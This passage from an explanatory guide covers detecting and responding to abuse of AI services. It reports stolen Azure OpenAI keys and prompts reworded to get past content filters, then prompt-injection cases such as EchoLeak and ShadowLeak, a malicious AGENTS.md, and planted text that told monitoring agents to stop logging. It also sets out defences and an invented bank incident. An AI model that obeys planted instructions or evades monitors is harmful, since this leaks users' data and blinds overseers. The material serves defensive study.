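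The earliest messages listed in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) date from 26 July 2024. Microsoft alleges that the scheme began before July, so this may only be when the company started looking.

The images exposed some of the thieves, but three of the users in the complaint had gained access unlawfully and did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. A content classifier would have had nothing to flag in their requests, so Microsoft could find them only through other evidence.

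Microsoft named the group Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group's members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted and supplied it, often at several price levels, and users made the images. A user typed a prompt into a simple form. The group's software added a stolen key and sent the request through a proxy, so Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, received it from the proxy and not the user's computer.

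The software also notified users when Azure had rejected a prompt. Users shared ways of rewording rejected prompts, and Microsoft later strengthened its filters against the methods it found.

### The lawsuit and the seized website

Microsoft filed its first complaint on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia for computer fraud, racketeering and other violations. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and unsealed the filings in January 2025, after the seizure.

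Microsoft then redirected the site's traffic to its own server to collect evidence, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft sues hackers over alleged use of breached Azure OpenAI services*. Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* says the company wanted to find out who ran the operation and how they made money from it.

Most of the group's known members lived abroad, so a US court could act against their web addresses more easily than against them. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction partly because the group had used .org and .net addresses, and the organisations that manage all such addresses are based in that state.

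The images also provided evidence because Azure had attached Content Credentials, hidden data that records where an image came from. This data helped investigators trace many of the images, and because it contained Microsoft's name, it also gave the company a trademark claim. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the whole case under trademark law.

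When the filings became public, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some apparently wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. One tip described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft has not confirmed. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It did not name two people in the United States, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

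By May 2025, Microsoft counted six people who had built the tools and ten who had used them, and was referring others to the police. It does not appear to have announced a judgment or any payment since. In its amended complaint, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each time the group got around its protections, which it alleges happened at least 2,500 times. That comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million under each of two copyright claims, but the money would be hard to collect from defendants abroad. Microsoft gives no total for its losses, saying only that they exceed the $5,000 minimum that American computer fraud law requires.

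The quarrels and tips show that the lawsuit disrupted this group. Microsoft calls the members' reaction a sign of powerful deterrence, but it is little evidence that other thieves were deterred, and Bitsight's findings from 2026 show that criminals still had a use for stolen keys.

### Signals in cloud and billing logs

A provider or customer can look for theft without reading any prompts. Each of the following signals can also have an innocent cause.

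| Signal | Why theft produces it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| New location or client software | The thief uses other computers and seldom has the owner's application | The owner changes its hosting company |
| Short requests to many models | The thief wants to know what the key can reach before using or selling it | A developer compares models |
| Requests for a model the owner never used | Buyers choose models for their own purposes | The owner adds a feature |
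| Sudden spending | The thief doesn't pay, and may lose access at any moment | A product launch, or a fault that repeats requests |
| Changes to logging settings | The thief wants to hide the activity from the owner | An administrator reduces storage costs |

An unexplained change to logging settings can be a sign of something more serious than a stolen API key. According to the complaint, Azure customers use API keys to request content and a separate interface to manage their resources. A thief with only an API key probably can't reach the logging settings, so a change to them suggests that the intruder has wider access to the customer's cloud account, in which case replacing one key would not be enough.

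Thieves can also avoid some signals. The hacking tool on the criminal forum lets the buyer cap spending, which may keep the owner's bill low enough to go unnoticed.

Several weak signals can add up to an alert. Suppose someone steals the key belonging to the travel agency in the first section, whose assistant has only ever used one text model. Assume the odds that a given key is in a thief's hands on a given night are 1 to 20,000. The log below and its ratios are invented. Each ratio is how many times more common an entry is for a stolen key than for an ordinary one. As with the linked accounts in copying campaigns, each ratio multiplies the odds.

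| Time | Entry in the log | Ratio | Odds of theft so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:11:04 | First request ever from this country | 20 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 02:11:04 | Sent by an unfamiliar script, not the booking assistant | 5 | 1 to 200 |
| 02:11:05 | Eight tiny requests to eight models, five of which fail | 20 | 1 to 10 |
| 02:12 | First image ever made on this account | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 03:00 | Spending in the past hour is 30 times the usual amount | 20 | 20 to 1 |

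By three o'clock the probability of theft is about 95%, although no single entry would have justified waking anyone. If the thief had set a low budget cap, the last entry would be missing and the probability would have reached only 50%.

The calculation treats the entries as independent, which they may not be. A new developer working from abroad could easily cause the first four in one evening. If the four together are only 200 times more common after a theft, rather than 20,000, the final odds are 1 to 5, or about 17%.

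At 17%, the provider could block the image model for the night, leave the agency's assistant running, and phone the agency. The agency knows whether it has hired a developer, so one call can settle the matter. If the provider suspected the account holder, it couldn't rely on the answer as much.

### How quickly thieves use leaked keys

A daily spending report may arrive long after the damage is done. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which programs use to identify themselves to other services, rather than for keys to AI models. The agents ran on ARTEX, a freely available security testing program.

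In one case, an agent found such a secret, signed in to the victim's systems and began copying data from a store of further secrets, all within five minutes of starting its search. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, but it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. An FBI alert described other ARTEX intrusions that went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

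Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes come from a single case and are not an average. They are also counted from the start of the search, not from when the secret leaked, so the secret could have been public for a day or a year before the agent looked. The case shows how little time an owner has once an attacker starts looking, but not how long a leaked key typically stays unused.

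To test how well such agents search, the security company GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated GitHub project and gave an ARTEX agent access to it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention credentials. One of the eight was a key that the fictional developer had deleted in the next edit, which the agent could still find because GitHub projects keep their old versions. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery.

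### Replacing the key and finding the leak

The first step is to revoke the key and give the owner a new one. Deleting the old key from the published code is not enough, as GitGuardian's test showed. Microsoft says in the complaint that the group would have kept using Microsoft customers' credentials beyond September 2024 if the company had not invalidated and replaced them. Revoking a key also stops the owner's application until the new one is in place, so a provider that revokes keys automatically needs fairly strong evidence or a quick way to reach the owner. The decision is easy when a key is public on GitHub, because it needs replacing whether or not anyone has abused it.

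The owner then has to find the leak, or the new key may be exposed the same way. GitHub's scanner helps by searching every version of a project and the discussions around it, and it is free for public projects. But the source isn't always clear. Microsoft said in its posts that the group collected credentials from public sources, but acknowledged in its complaint that it does not know exactly how the group obtained all of them.

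The next step is to review what the thief generated. This clears the owner of blame and may identify people who appear in abusive images. Microsoft says it shared information about the images with known victims. The review can have gaps because Azure stores prompts and outputs for no more than 30 days, and it stores none for customers whom Microsoft has allowed to switch off abuse monitoring. Microsoft alleges wire fraud lasting at least 53 days, from 26 July to 17 September. An investigation that began on the last day would have missed the first three weeks, unless somebody had already saved the records.

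Limits on the new key can reduce the damage from another theft. If the agency's key had worked only with its one text model, the thief could not have made images. A spending cap limits the bill, but the booking assistant also stops working if a thief reaches the cap. Microsoft recommends that customers use managed identities instead of stored keys where they can. A managed identity lets one cloud service prove its identity to another without a secret in the code.

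The last step is to recover the money, but the owner's position is weak. Microsoft says it helped affected customers improve their security but mentions no refunds, and it seeks damages in court only for itself. The customer agreement quoted in the complaint makes customers responsible for how their end users behave, though it is debatable whether that clause covers a thief. To get charges removed, an owner will at least need logs that separate the thief's requests from its own.

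Banning an account that was accessed with a stolen key would further harm its owner, a customer who has already lost money. In the copying campaigns, the provider could close fraudulent accounts without harming an honest owner.

Azure's ordinary abuse procedure could mistakenly cut off a customer whose access was stolen. Once confirmed abuse reaches a set threshold, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers who don't fix it, and may suspend them without that chance if the abuse is severe or recurring. The victim may first learn of the theft from this email, and could lose the service as well as the money if nobody reads it.

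### Decoys that record the thieves

A honeypot is a decoy system for attracting and recording attackers. Ordinary customers have no reason to use it, so nearly all its visitors are suspicious, although some will be researchers surveying the internet. A honeypot therefore largely avoids the base-rate problem.

Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes what Amazon learned from MadPot, its worldwide network of decoys. Some of them imitated services that give access to language models. Attackers' agents, again running on ARTEX, sent these decoys requests that contained the agents' own records of their campaigns. The decoys probably received these records because they took the place of the agents' model, and an agent normally sends its model a history of the work so far.

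According to the records, the campaign's agents broke into gateways and other AI applications on the open internet, took the keys, checked that each one worked and added it to a shared pool. The agents then used keys from the pool to make the model requests they needed to find more keys. The operators had told them to grade every stolen credential by what it could access, which would produce the short test requests in the table of signals above.

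The campaign began on 3 October 2026. Amazon says it disrupted the campaign on 5 November, and it also warned AWS customers who might have been affected. The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the agents may not have broken into all of them. Amazon's attribution of the campaign to groups connected with China is tentative because it rests on clues that others could imitate, such as the language of the prompts and time-zone settings.

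A decoy such as MadPot records only the attackers who contact it. It would miss someone who buys a working key on a forum and uses it directly with the provider. Finding that person would require the provider's or the key owner's logs.

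## Attacks hidden in documents and web pages: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

When a thief uses a stolen key, the account's activity usually changes in ways the provider or owner can notice. In a prompt injection attack, the account and its user are genuine, so the provider has no hostile account to ban. Monitoring has to detect either the text planted in the emails, documents or web pages that the model reads, or the model's resulting actions.

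In June 2025, researchers at the security start-up Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. They named it EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

### What EchoLeak put at risk

Copilot answers questions about a company's work by searching the material its user can access and adding relevant passages to the model's input. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the search covers the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot could place that email in the same input as confidential files.

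Instructions in such an email could make Copilot write private data into a web address that the user's software then contacted automatically. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user did not have to click on anything, although the attack worked only if the user asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* lists what could have leaked: the whole chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's systems, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

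Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings are based on an attack that requires no account and no help from the user.

Copilot already had protections against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that limited where Copilot's page could load images from. The attack got past all three. The classifier worked by estimating probabilities, but the link filter and the browser policy were fixed rules, and the researchers found cases that the rules did not cover.

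### Five months from report to fix

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), which draws on an interview with Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss said the five months it took were very long for a flaw like this. The problem was new, so part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining it to them. Aim published its research on 11 June, after Microsoft had changed its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

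Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected its customers, and Aim knew of no victims either. Reddy and Gujral report only that there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. This weaker claim is easier to support because a search for past attacks can find only what the logs recorded. In its statement to Fortune, Microsoft did not explain what it had checked. Victims would have had little to report, since Copilot could conceal which email the instructions came from.

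Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs writes in its FAQ that organisations can label sensitive files or stop Copilot from reading outside emails. Both may be right, because Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. A company that turns on such an option loses Copilot's help with emails from its customers and suppliers.

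### Checking content before the model reads it

Monitoring can act as soon as outside content arrives. Microsoft trained its classifier for this, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages, and Microsoft (2025) says it continually updates the classifier. When Prompt Shields flags something, the application has to block the prompt or apply another defense. The alert can also go to the customer's security staff, who can compare it with other incidents.

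Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes similar classifiers for its assistant Gemini. If they flag one email out of several, Gemini leaves it out and answers from the rest. If they flag everything, Gemini gives no answer. The user sees a notice that Google's defences intervened. The article's figure of more than 99.9% measures how much spam, phishing and malware Gmail blocks, not how many planted instructions the classifiers find.

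Planted instructions are hard to recognise because work emails are full of instructions. A manager may well ask a colleague to collect staff records and send them to a supplier, and a language model could take the same request as an order. Ravia adds that classifiers need good collections of real injections for training, and these are scarce. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective attacks to the tricks fraudsters play on people, and says filters on incoming text do not usually catch fully developed ones. To catch them, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without knowing the facts. For example, it cannot tell from an email alone whether the personnel department really asked for those records.

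Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a classifier stops 95% of planted emails and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends 50 different ones has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The provider cannot ban the sender, who has no account with the service, but the email system can block the sender's address.

A stricter classifier is worse for honest users because it removes more harmless items. If a company's assistants read two million emails and documents a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would remove about 2,000 harmless items daily. An employee might rely on a summary that leaves out a real customer's complaint, so the notice that Google displays is important.

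Microsoft also tries to help the model tell the user's words from outside text. Its Spotlighting technique marks the outside text, for instance with a special character between words, and instructs the model not to obey anything marked. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not alert anyone to them.

### Comparing actions with the user's request

A monitor can also check the actions a model proposes before they are carried out. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains how Google does this for Chrome's agent. One model reads web pages and plans each step, which exposes it to planted text. Before the browser carries out a step, a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether it serves the user's stated goal.

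Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a planted product review contains an instruction to open the user's email. The critic should reject this step because it does not help buy a shirt. The critic then sends its reason to the planning model, which can try something else. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

The critic receives only a short description of the proposed action and never the web page, so planted text cannot reach it directly. But it also has less context. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and planted text changes the account number, the payment still appears to match the request. This kind of check works best when the attacker's goal is quite different from the user's.

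Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. A separate check, which likewise never reads web content, decides whether a site is relevant. In the full design, the agent can only read some sites, but can also click and type on others. Google started with a simpler version that keeps a single list of allowed sites.

Tests of monitors that watch actions have given mixed results. Pramod and colleagues' monitor reached an AUC of 0.99 on planted instructions, but Abbasi and colleagues' detector, which also examined tool calls, did much worse. Its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained attacks, which implies that it was only about four times as likely to flag a hijacked session as a harmless one. If one session in 100,000 were hijacked, that detector would raise about 25,000 false alerts for each true one.

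Attackers could not adapt in either test. Parker gives no detection or false positive rates for Chrome's critic, so it is unclear which of the two results is closer to the critic's performance.

Such a check also has to finish before the action starts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an experiment by the security company Salt Labs on Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail. Manus recognised one planted email as malicious and stopped. When the researchers disguised the instructions better, Manus warned the user only after it had run the attacker's code. Its developers have since fixed the flaw.

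### Asking the user to confirm

When software cannot determine whether an action is safe, it can prompt the user to decide. Chrome's agent requests confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to request confirmation before it pays for something or sends a message. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. According to Fortune (2025), Watch Mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser helps users follow what the built-in agent does on sensitive sites.

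Users who know what they asked for can catch things that a classifier misses, such as an unfamiliar payee on an invoice. But people stop reading warnings that are nearly always false. OpenAI says that if rules about links are too strict, frequent warnings can train users to click through them without thinking. Developers therefore have to limit confirmations to a few serious actions, and an attacker can look for ways to do harm through actions that don't require confirmation.

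### Checking what leaves

OpenAI says most of the attacks it observes against ChatGPT are attempts to send secrets from a conversation to an outsider. It says most of these attempts that it knows about fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it has Safe Url, which checks whether what ChatGPT is about to send contains information from the conversation.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works for web addresses. A web address can carry data as well as a destination, and the site that receives the request can record the whole address. OpenAI compares the exact address with an index of public web addresses instead of relying on a list of trusted websites, because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere. A program builds the index by browsing the web, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations.

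If the address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. An address that ends in a user's passport number would not be in the index, because nobody would have published it. When an address is not in the index, OpenAI either tells the agent to find another way or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The method can stop a leak however cleverly the attacker wrote the planted instructions, since OpenAI does not need to recognise them. It also has false positives, because a harmless page published that morning, or a harmless private link to a shared document, may be missing from the index. OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak data through the address itself. Checking addresses does not prevent a much slower leak that Microsoft describes, in which the attacker learns a single bit each time by observing whether an agent uses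 a certain tool.

Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, and Google says EchoLeak's method would therefore not have worked on it. Gemini also removes suspicious links from its answers.

Who can see the outgoing request depends on where it starts. In EchoLeak, it started from the user's software. In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, researchers planted instructions in an email to a user who had connected Gmail to Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company that relied only on records from its browsers, computers and network could have missed the request, but OpenAI was in a position to check it.

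Some injections bias an assistant's advice without sending any data out. Microsoft warns of instructions hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. In its hypothetical example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog and, weeks later, asks an assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one company because of the hidden instructions. This is hard to detect because there is no suspicious link or tool call, and the text that caused the bad advice came from a different conversation.

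### Limits on what a hijacked assistant can do

Studies that let attackers adapt to published detectors have generally found that the attackers could get past most of them. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, more than 800 participants could also change their attacks in response to the defences. Microsoft published over 370,000 of their prompts for other researchers to use.

The developers reply that detection is only one layer. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It says it designs its systems so that even if some injections succeed, they do not harm customers. Microsoft likewise advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie,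 so it limits how much the worker can refund.

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this type of theft. For example, an assistant that summarises strangers' emails could work without access to confidential files. Atlas has a logged-out mode in which the agent browses without the user's accounts, so an attacker who hijacks it can steal less.

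This is a better answer than promising a perfect classifier, but EchoLeak is a reason to be cautious about the word "guarantee". Copilot's link filter was also a fixed rule, and it failed because it didn't cover every form a link could take. A rule forbidding all outgoing links would have been safer but far less convenient. Limits on access have a similar drawback, because people use these assistants to combine information from many places. Gruss thinks the lasting solution is to redesign agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, either in the model or in the software around it.

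### Finding new attacks and updating the agent

Since attackers keep changing their methods, developers attack their own agents and use the results to update their defences. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for its browser agent:

1. A language model acts as the attacker and proposes a planted instruction.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
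3. The attacker studies the record, changes the instruction and tries again several times before it settles on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for success, so it improves over many attempts.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

In one test, the attacker planted an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter. When the simulated user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. In December 2025, the company gave all Atlas users a new version of the agent trained on such attacks.

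OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's protected reasoning, which outsiders normally cannot. That may help OpenAI find a weakness first, but there are many to find and fix, and a criminal needs only one. OpenAI itself thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar process for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office programs. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tests, paid outside researchers and public reports, and removes duplicates. It can block an urgent threat quickly by changing a setting, such as a rule for links or a text pattern to reject. To retrain a classifier, which takes longer, Google generates variants of each attack, trains on some and keeps others for testing. It then runs simulated attacks with and without the new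 defence. Gavish says attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no figures.

Testing the classifier on variants it has not seen is sensible, but those variants are still based on known attacks. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier did better against the jailbreaks it was trained on than against altered ones, and an entirely new attack could be even harder to detect.

More training material does not always help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain one attack repeated in many wordings. An automated attacker may be especially likely to produce such repeats because it is rewarded for repeating whatever works. The number of attacks found is therefore a poor measure of progress, and removing duplicates,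 as Google does, is worth the effort.

Coding agents pose a further problem because they are supposed to obey certain files. Many read a project's standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's downloads folder in 2026. It contained instructions to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. The company reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and argues that there is no bug to patch because the agents did what their makers intended. Developers could train agents to distrust strange instructions, but the agents would still have to follow the unusual ones that programmers legitimately write. It may be easier to control which folders an agent takes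 instructions from and to keep approval steps switched on.

### Planted instructions in live use

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of the public web for planted instructions. It used an archive of two to three billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, experiments or attempts to promote websites. A few were meant to make an agent send out passwords or other data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it did not observe significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as those researchers had published in 2025.

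The number of malicious cases found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev. These figures count planted text, not successful attacks, so they show that people are trying but not how often agents followed the planted instructions. The search left out social media and could not cover private emails and documents, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive.

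Attackers also hide instructions in add-ons for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study by Ox Security, which sells security software. Between July and October 2026, 22% of the tool servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained planted instructions or misleading tool descriptions, as did 26% of the suspicious agent skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular job. These are shares of components Ox had already flagged, not of all components. The study also found that 82% were malicious from the first version Ox observed. Monitoring for unexpected changes would have missed those, because there was no clean version to compare them with.

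According to the company, monitoring caught the planted file in the Forever Security case before it did meaningful damage. The company could not establish how the file got there, but assumes that the user's browser downloaded it from a compromised website.

In another case, attackers manipulated the AI agents that were monitoring for attacks. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (October 2026) relays an account by Adrien Merveille, the French technical director of the security company Check Point. An unnamed company had AI agents read its security logs for signs of intrusion. Hackers put instructions in their web requests for the agents to stop logging activity from a certain address for ten minutes. The agents obeyed, the attack went unnoticed, and the hackers later told the agents to resume normal work. Nobody has independently confirmed the story, but the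 weakness it describes is plausible, since logs contain text that attackers can write. The company could have prevented this by letting the agents read the logs but not change what the logging system records.

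## Running detection and response in an organisation that uses AI

A company that builds on somebody else's model needs a plan for attacks on its own assistant. Much of that plan is ordinary security work: confirming the attack, stopping it, finding out what happened, repairing the weakness and restoring the service. Specialists disagree about how much AI changes this work. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), a collection of abstracts from a workshop at the American standards agency, contains three views. Robert Saul, who runs AWS's incident response team for customers, says the planning cycle is the same but applied to new assets. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agrees that the cycle holds, but thinks AI agents create a gap in each phase. James Perry of CrowdStrike, which investigates break-ins for other companies, says traditional methods were not designed for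 AI systems, whose activity often goes unlogged.

### An invented bank and its logs

The following incident is invented. A bank based in Ireland, with a licensed branch in New York and some customers in California, runs an assistant on a model rented from a provider. Customers log in and ask about their balances and payments. The assistant answers by using a lookup tool that fetches account details from the bank's records. The tool can read every account, so only the model's instructions and a filter on its answers keep one customer from seeing another's data.

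What investigators can establish after an attack depends on what the bank recorded before it.

| What the bank logs | What it can later establish |
|---|---|
| Time, customer login and device | Who sent a request, and whether several logins used one phone |
| A session number attached to every step | Which question led to which lookup and answer |
| Prompt and answer | What the attacker tried, and exactly what the assistant disclosed |
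| Retrieved documents | Whether planted text caused a lookup that the customer never asked for |
| Tool calls, with the account requested and the result | Whose data left the bank's records, even if no answer contained it |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the filter | Whether the weakness arrived with a recent change |
| Each decision by the filter | Which attempts it stopped |

Most of these fields appear in *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. Its list of twelve attributes leaves out the filter's version and decisions. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them from the American non-profit MITRE, fills part of this gap. It recommends logging the filter's decisions and the agent's identity and intermediate steps. *Input threats*, by the volunteer security project OWASP, has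 a shorter list that covers date, time, user, inputs, outputs and system behaviour, while RAND names no fields.

Prompt logs record the private things people tell a bank's assistant. CoSAI asks for privacy controls on these logs but doesn't specify any. The invented bank encrypts prompts and answers, and two employees have to agree before anyone can read them. It also stores a keyed hash of each account number, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. The same account number always gives the same hash, so analysts can count how many accounts someone asked about through one login without learning whose they were. A hash without a key would offer little protection, because a thief could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit numbers and look for matches.

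The bank could store hashes of the prompts and answers too, instead of encrypted text. That would protect customers better, but investigators could never find out what the assistant had told an attacker.

### Two detection rules

The bank's first rule raises an alert when lookups of accounts that the logged-in customer does not own total 15 or more in an hour across all sessions.

Honest customers cause some of these lookups, for example by mistyping a digit. If such mistakes are independent and average four an hour, the Poisson distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 50,000 of seeing 15 or more in a given hour. If the assistant becomes popular and the average doubles to eight, the chance rises to about 1 in 58, which means a false alarm at least every two or three days. Mistakes would also stop being independent if the bank released an app update that dropped the last digit of every account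 number. CoSAI advises calibrating alerts against a baseline but doesn't suggest a number, and neither does MITRE or RAND.

The rule counts across all sessions because an attacker can spread requests over several of them. MITRE recommends setting limits for each user, key and device, and watching for people who rotate accounts to get around those limits.

The second rule looks for a sequence of events in one session:

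1. The model or the filter refuses a request about somebody else's account.
2. The customer asks again in different words within ten minutes.
3. The assistant looks up an account that the customer does not own.

A woman who manages her elderly father's money could trigger this rule. The assistant refuses to discuss his account, she explains that she has power of attorney, and the assistant then looks the account up. She may be entitled to the information, and the branch may not have recorded her authority yet. The rule also misses an attacker who is refused in one session and tries again in another.

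Both rules depend on knowing which accounts each customer owns. A bank that knows this could make the lookup tool refuse requests for any other account, which would be better than an alert. In the example, the lookup tool cannot do this because the ownership records are in an older system that the monitoring software can read but the tool cannot.

### The first hour

At 02:47, the threshold rule raises an alert. Five minutes later, the sequence rule raises another for one of the sessions involved. The bank decided in advance that software should switch off the lookup tool if both rules trigger within ten minutes, so the lookups stop at 02:52. The analyst on duty starts reading the alerts at 03:05.

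Three of the 15 lookups are typing mistakes. The other 12 come from six logins used to look up account numbers in order, usually only one or two per session. A fault that mixed up customers could also have caused lookups of the wrong accounts, so the analyst has to rule that out. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents predate assistants like this one, and companies may be slow to publicise attacks, so the figure is a weak guide to this alert. The reworded requests after refusals are better evidence, and by 03:40 the analyst is confident that this is an attack and that customers' data has leaked.

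The guides disagree about whether that distinction matters. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, use the definition from the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which says an AI cybersecurity incident must endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information "without lawful authority". They put misuse and malfunction in a separate category, with separate guidance to follow. Brennen, who works for the technology investor In-Q-Tel, counts as an incident any unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes actual or potential harm, with or without an attacker. Her definition suits the first hour better, since the bank has to stop the lookups either way. Separate categories become useful later, when the bank decides whether to look for a culprit.

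The bank has also settled in advance who decides what.

| Step | Who decides | What software can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The analyst on duty, then an incident commander who formally declares an incident | Gather every session that shares a login or device |
| Containment | The incident commander, who consults the lawyers before taking the whole assistant offline | Switch off the lookup tool |
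| Evidence | The lead investigator | Copy the logs and block their deletion |
| Repair | The assistant's engineers propose a fix and the commander approves it | Replay the attack and a set of harmless questions |
| Recovery | The manager responsible for the assistant | Switch the tool off again if either rule triggers |
| Review | The commander, who gives each task an owner | Assemble a timeline |

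CoSAI's sample division of duties also makes the commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. Lawyers are only informed of the declaration. That role is too passive for a bank, because some legal deadlines start at about that moment.

### Containment without losing evidence

In an ordinary break-in, responders often disconnect the infected computer from the network. In the invented case, the bank's computers are not infected, and the attackers reached the data through a tool that was working as designed. Lambros argues that containment for AI agents has to act on what the agent is authorised to do, and the case supports him. If the bank turns off the lookup tool, the assistant can still explain how to report a lost card.

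Brennen says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, so every system needs a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The bank, for example, plans to direct balance questions to its ordinary app. Without such a plan, the commander might hesitate at night to switch off a system that thousands of people will want in the morning.

Somebody may have stolen the six logins, so their owners may be victims too. The bank blocks those logins, freezes outgoing payments and phones the account holders. It could instead leave the attackers connected to study them, and Brennen says every response policy should address that choice. Here, the bank has little to gain from waiting because customers' data is leaking.

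CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before they contain an attack. This makes sense when containment destroys evidence. For example, CoSAI suggests purging the conversation history of an assistant with a memory, which would also erase the attacker's words. But switching off the lookup tool deletes nothing, so the bank was right to do it before making copies. CoSAI also recommends copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but the bank cannot do this because the provider holds them.

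### Reconstructing what the assistant said

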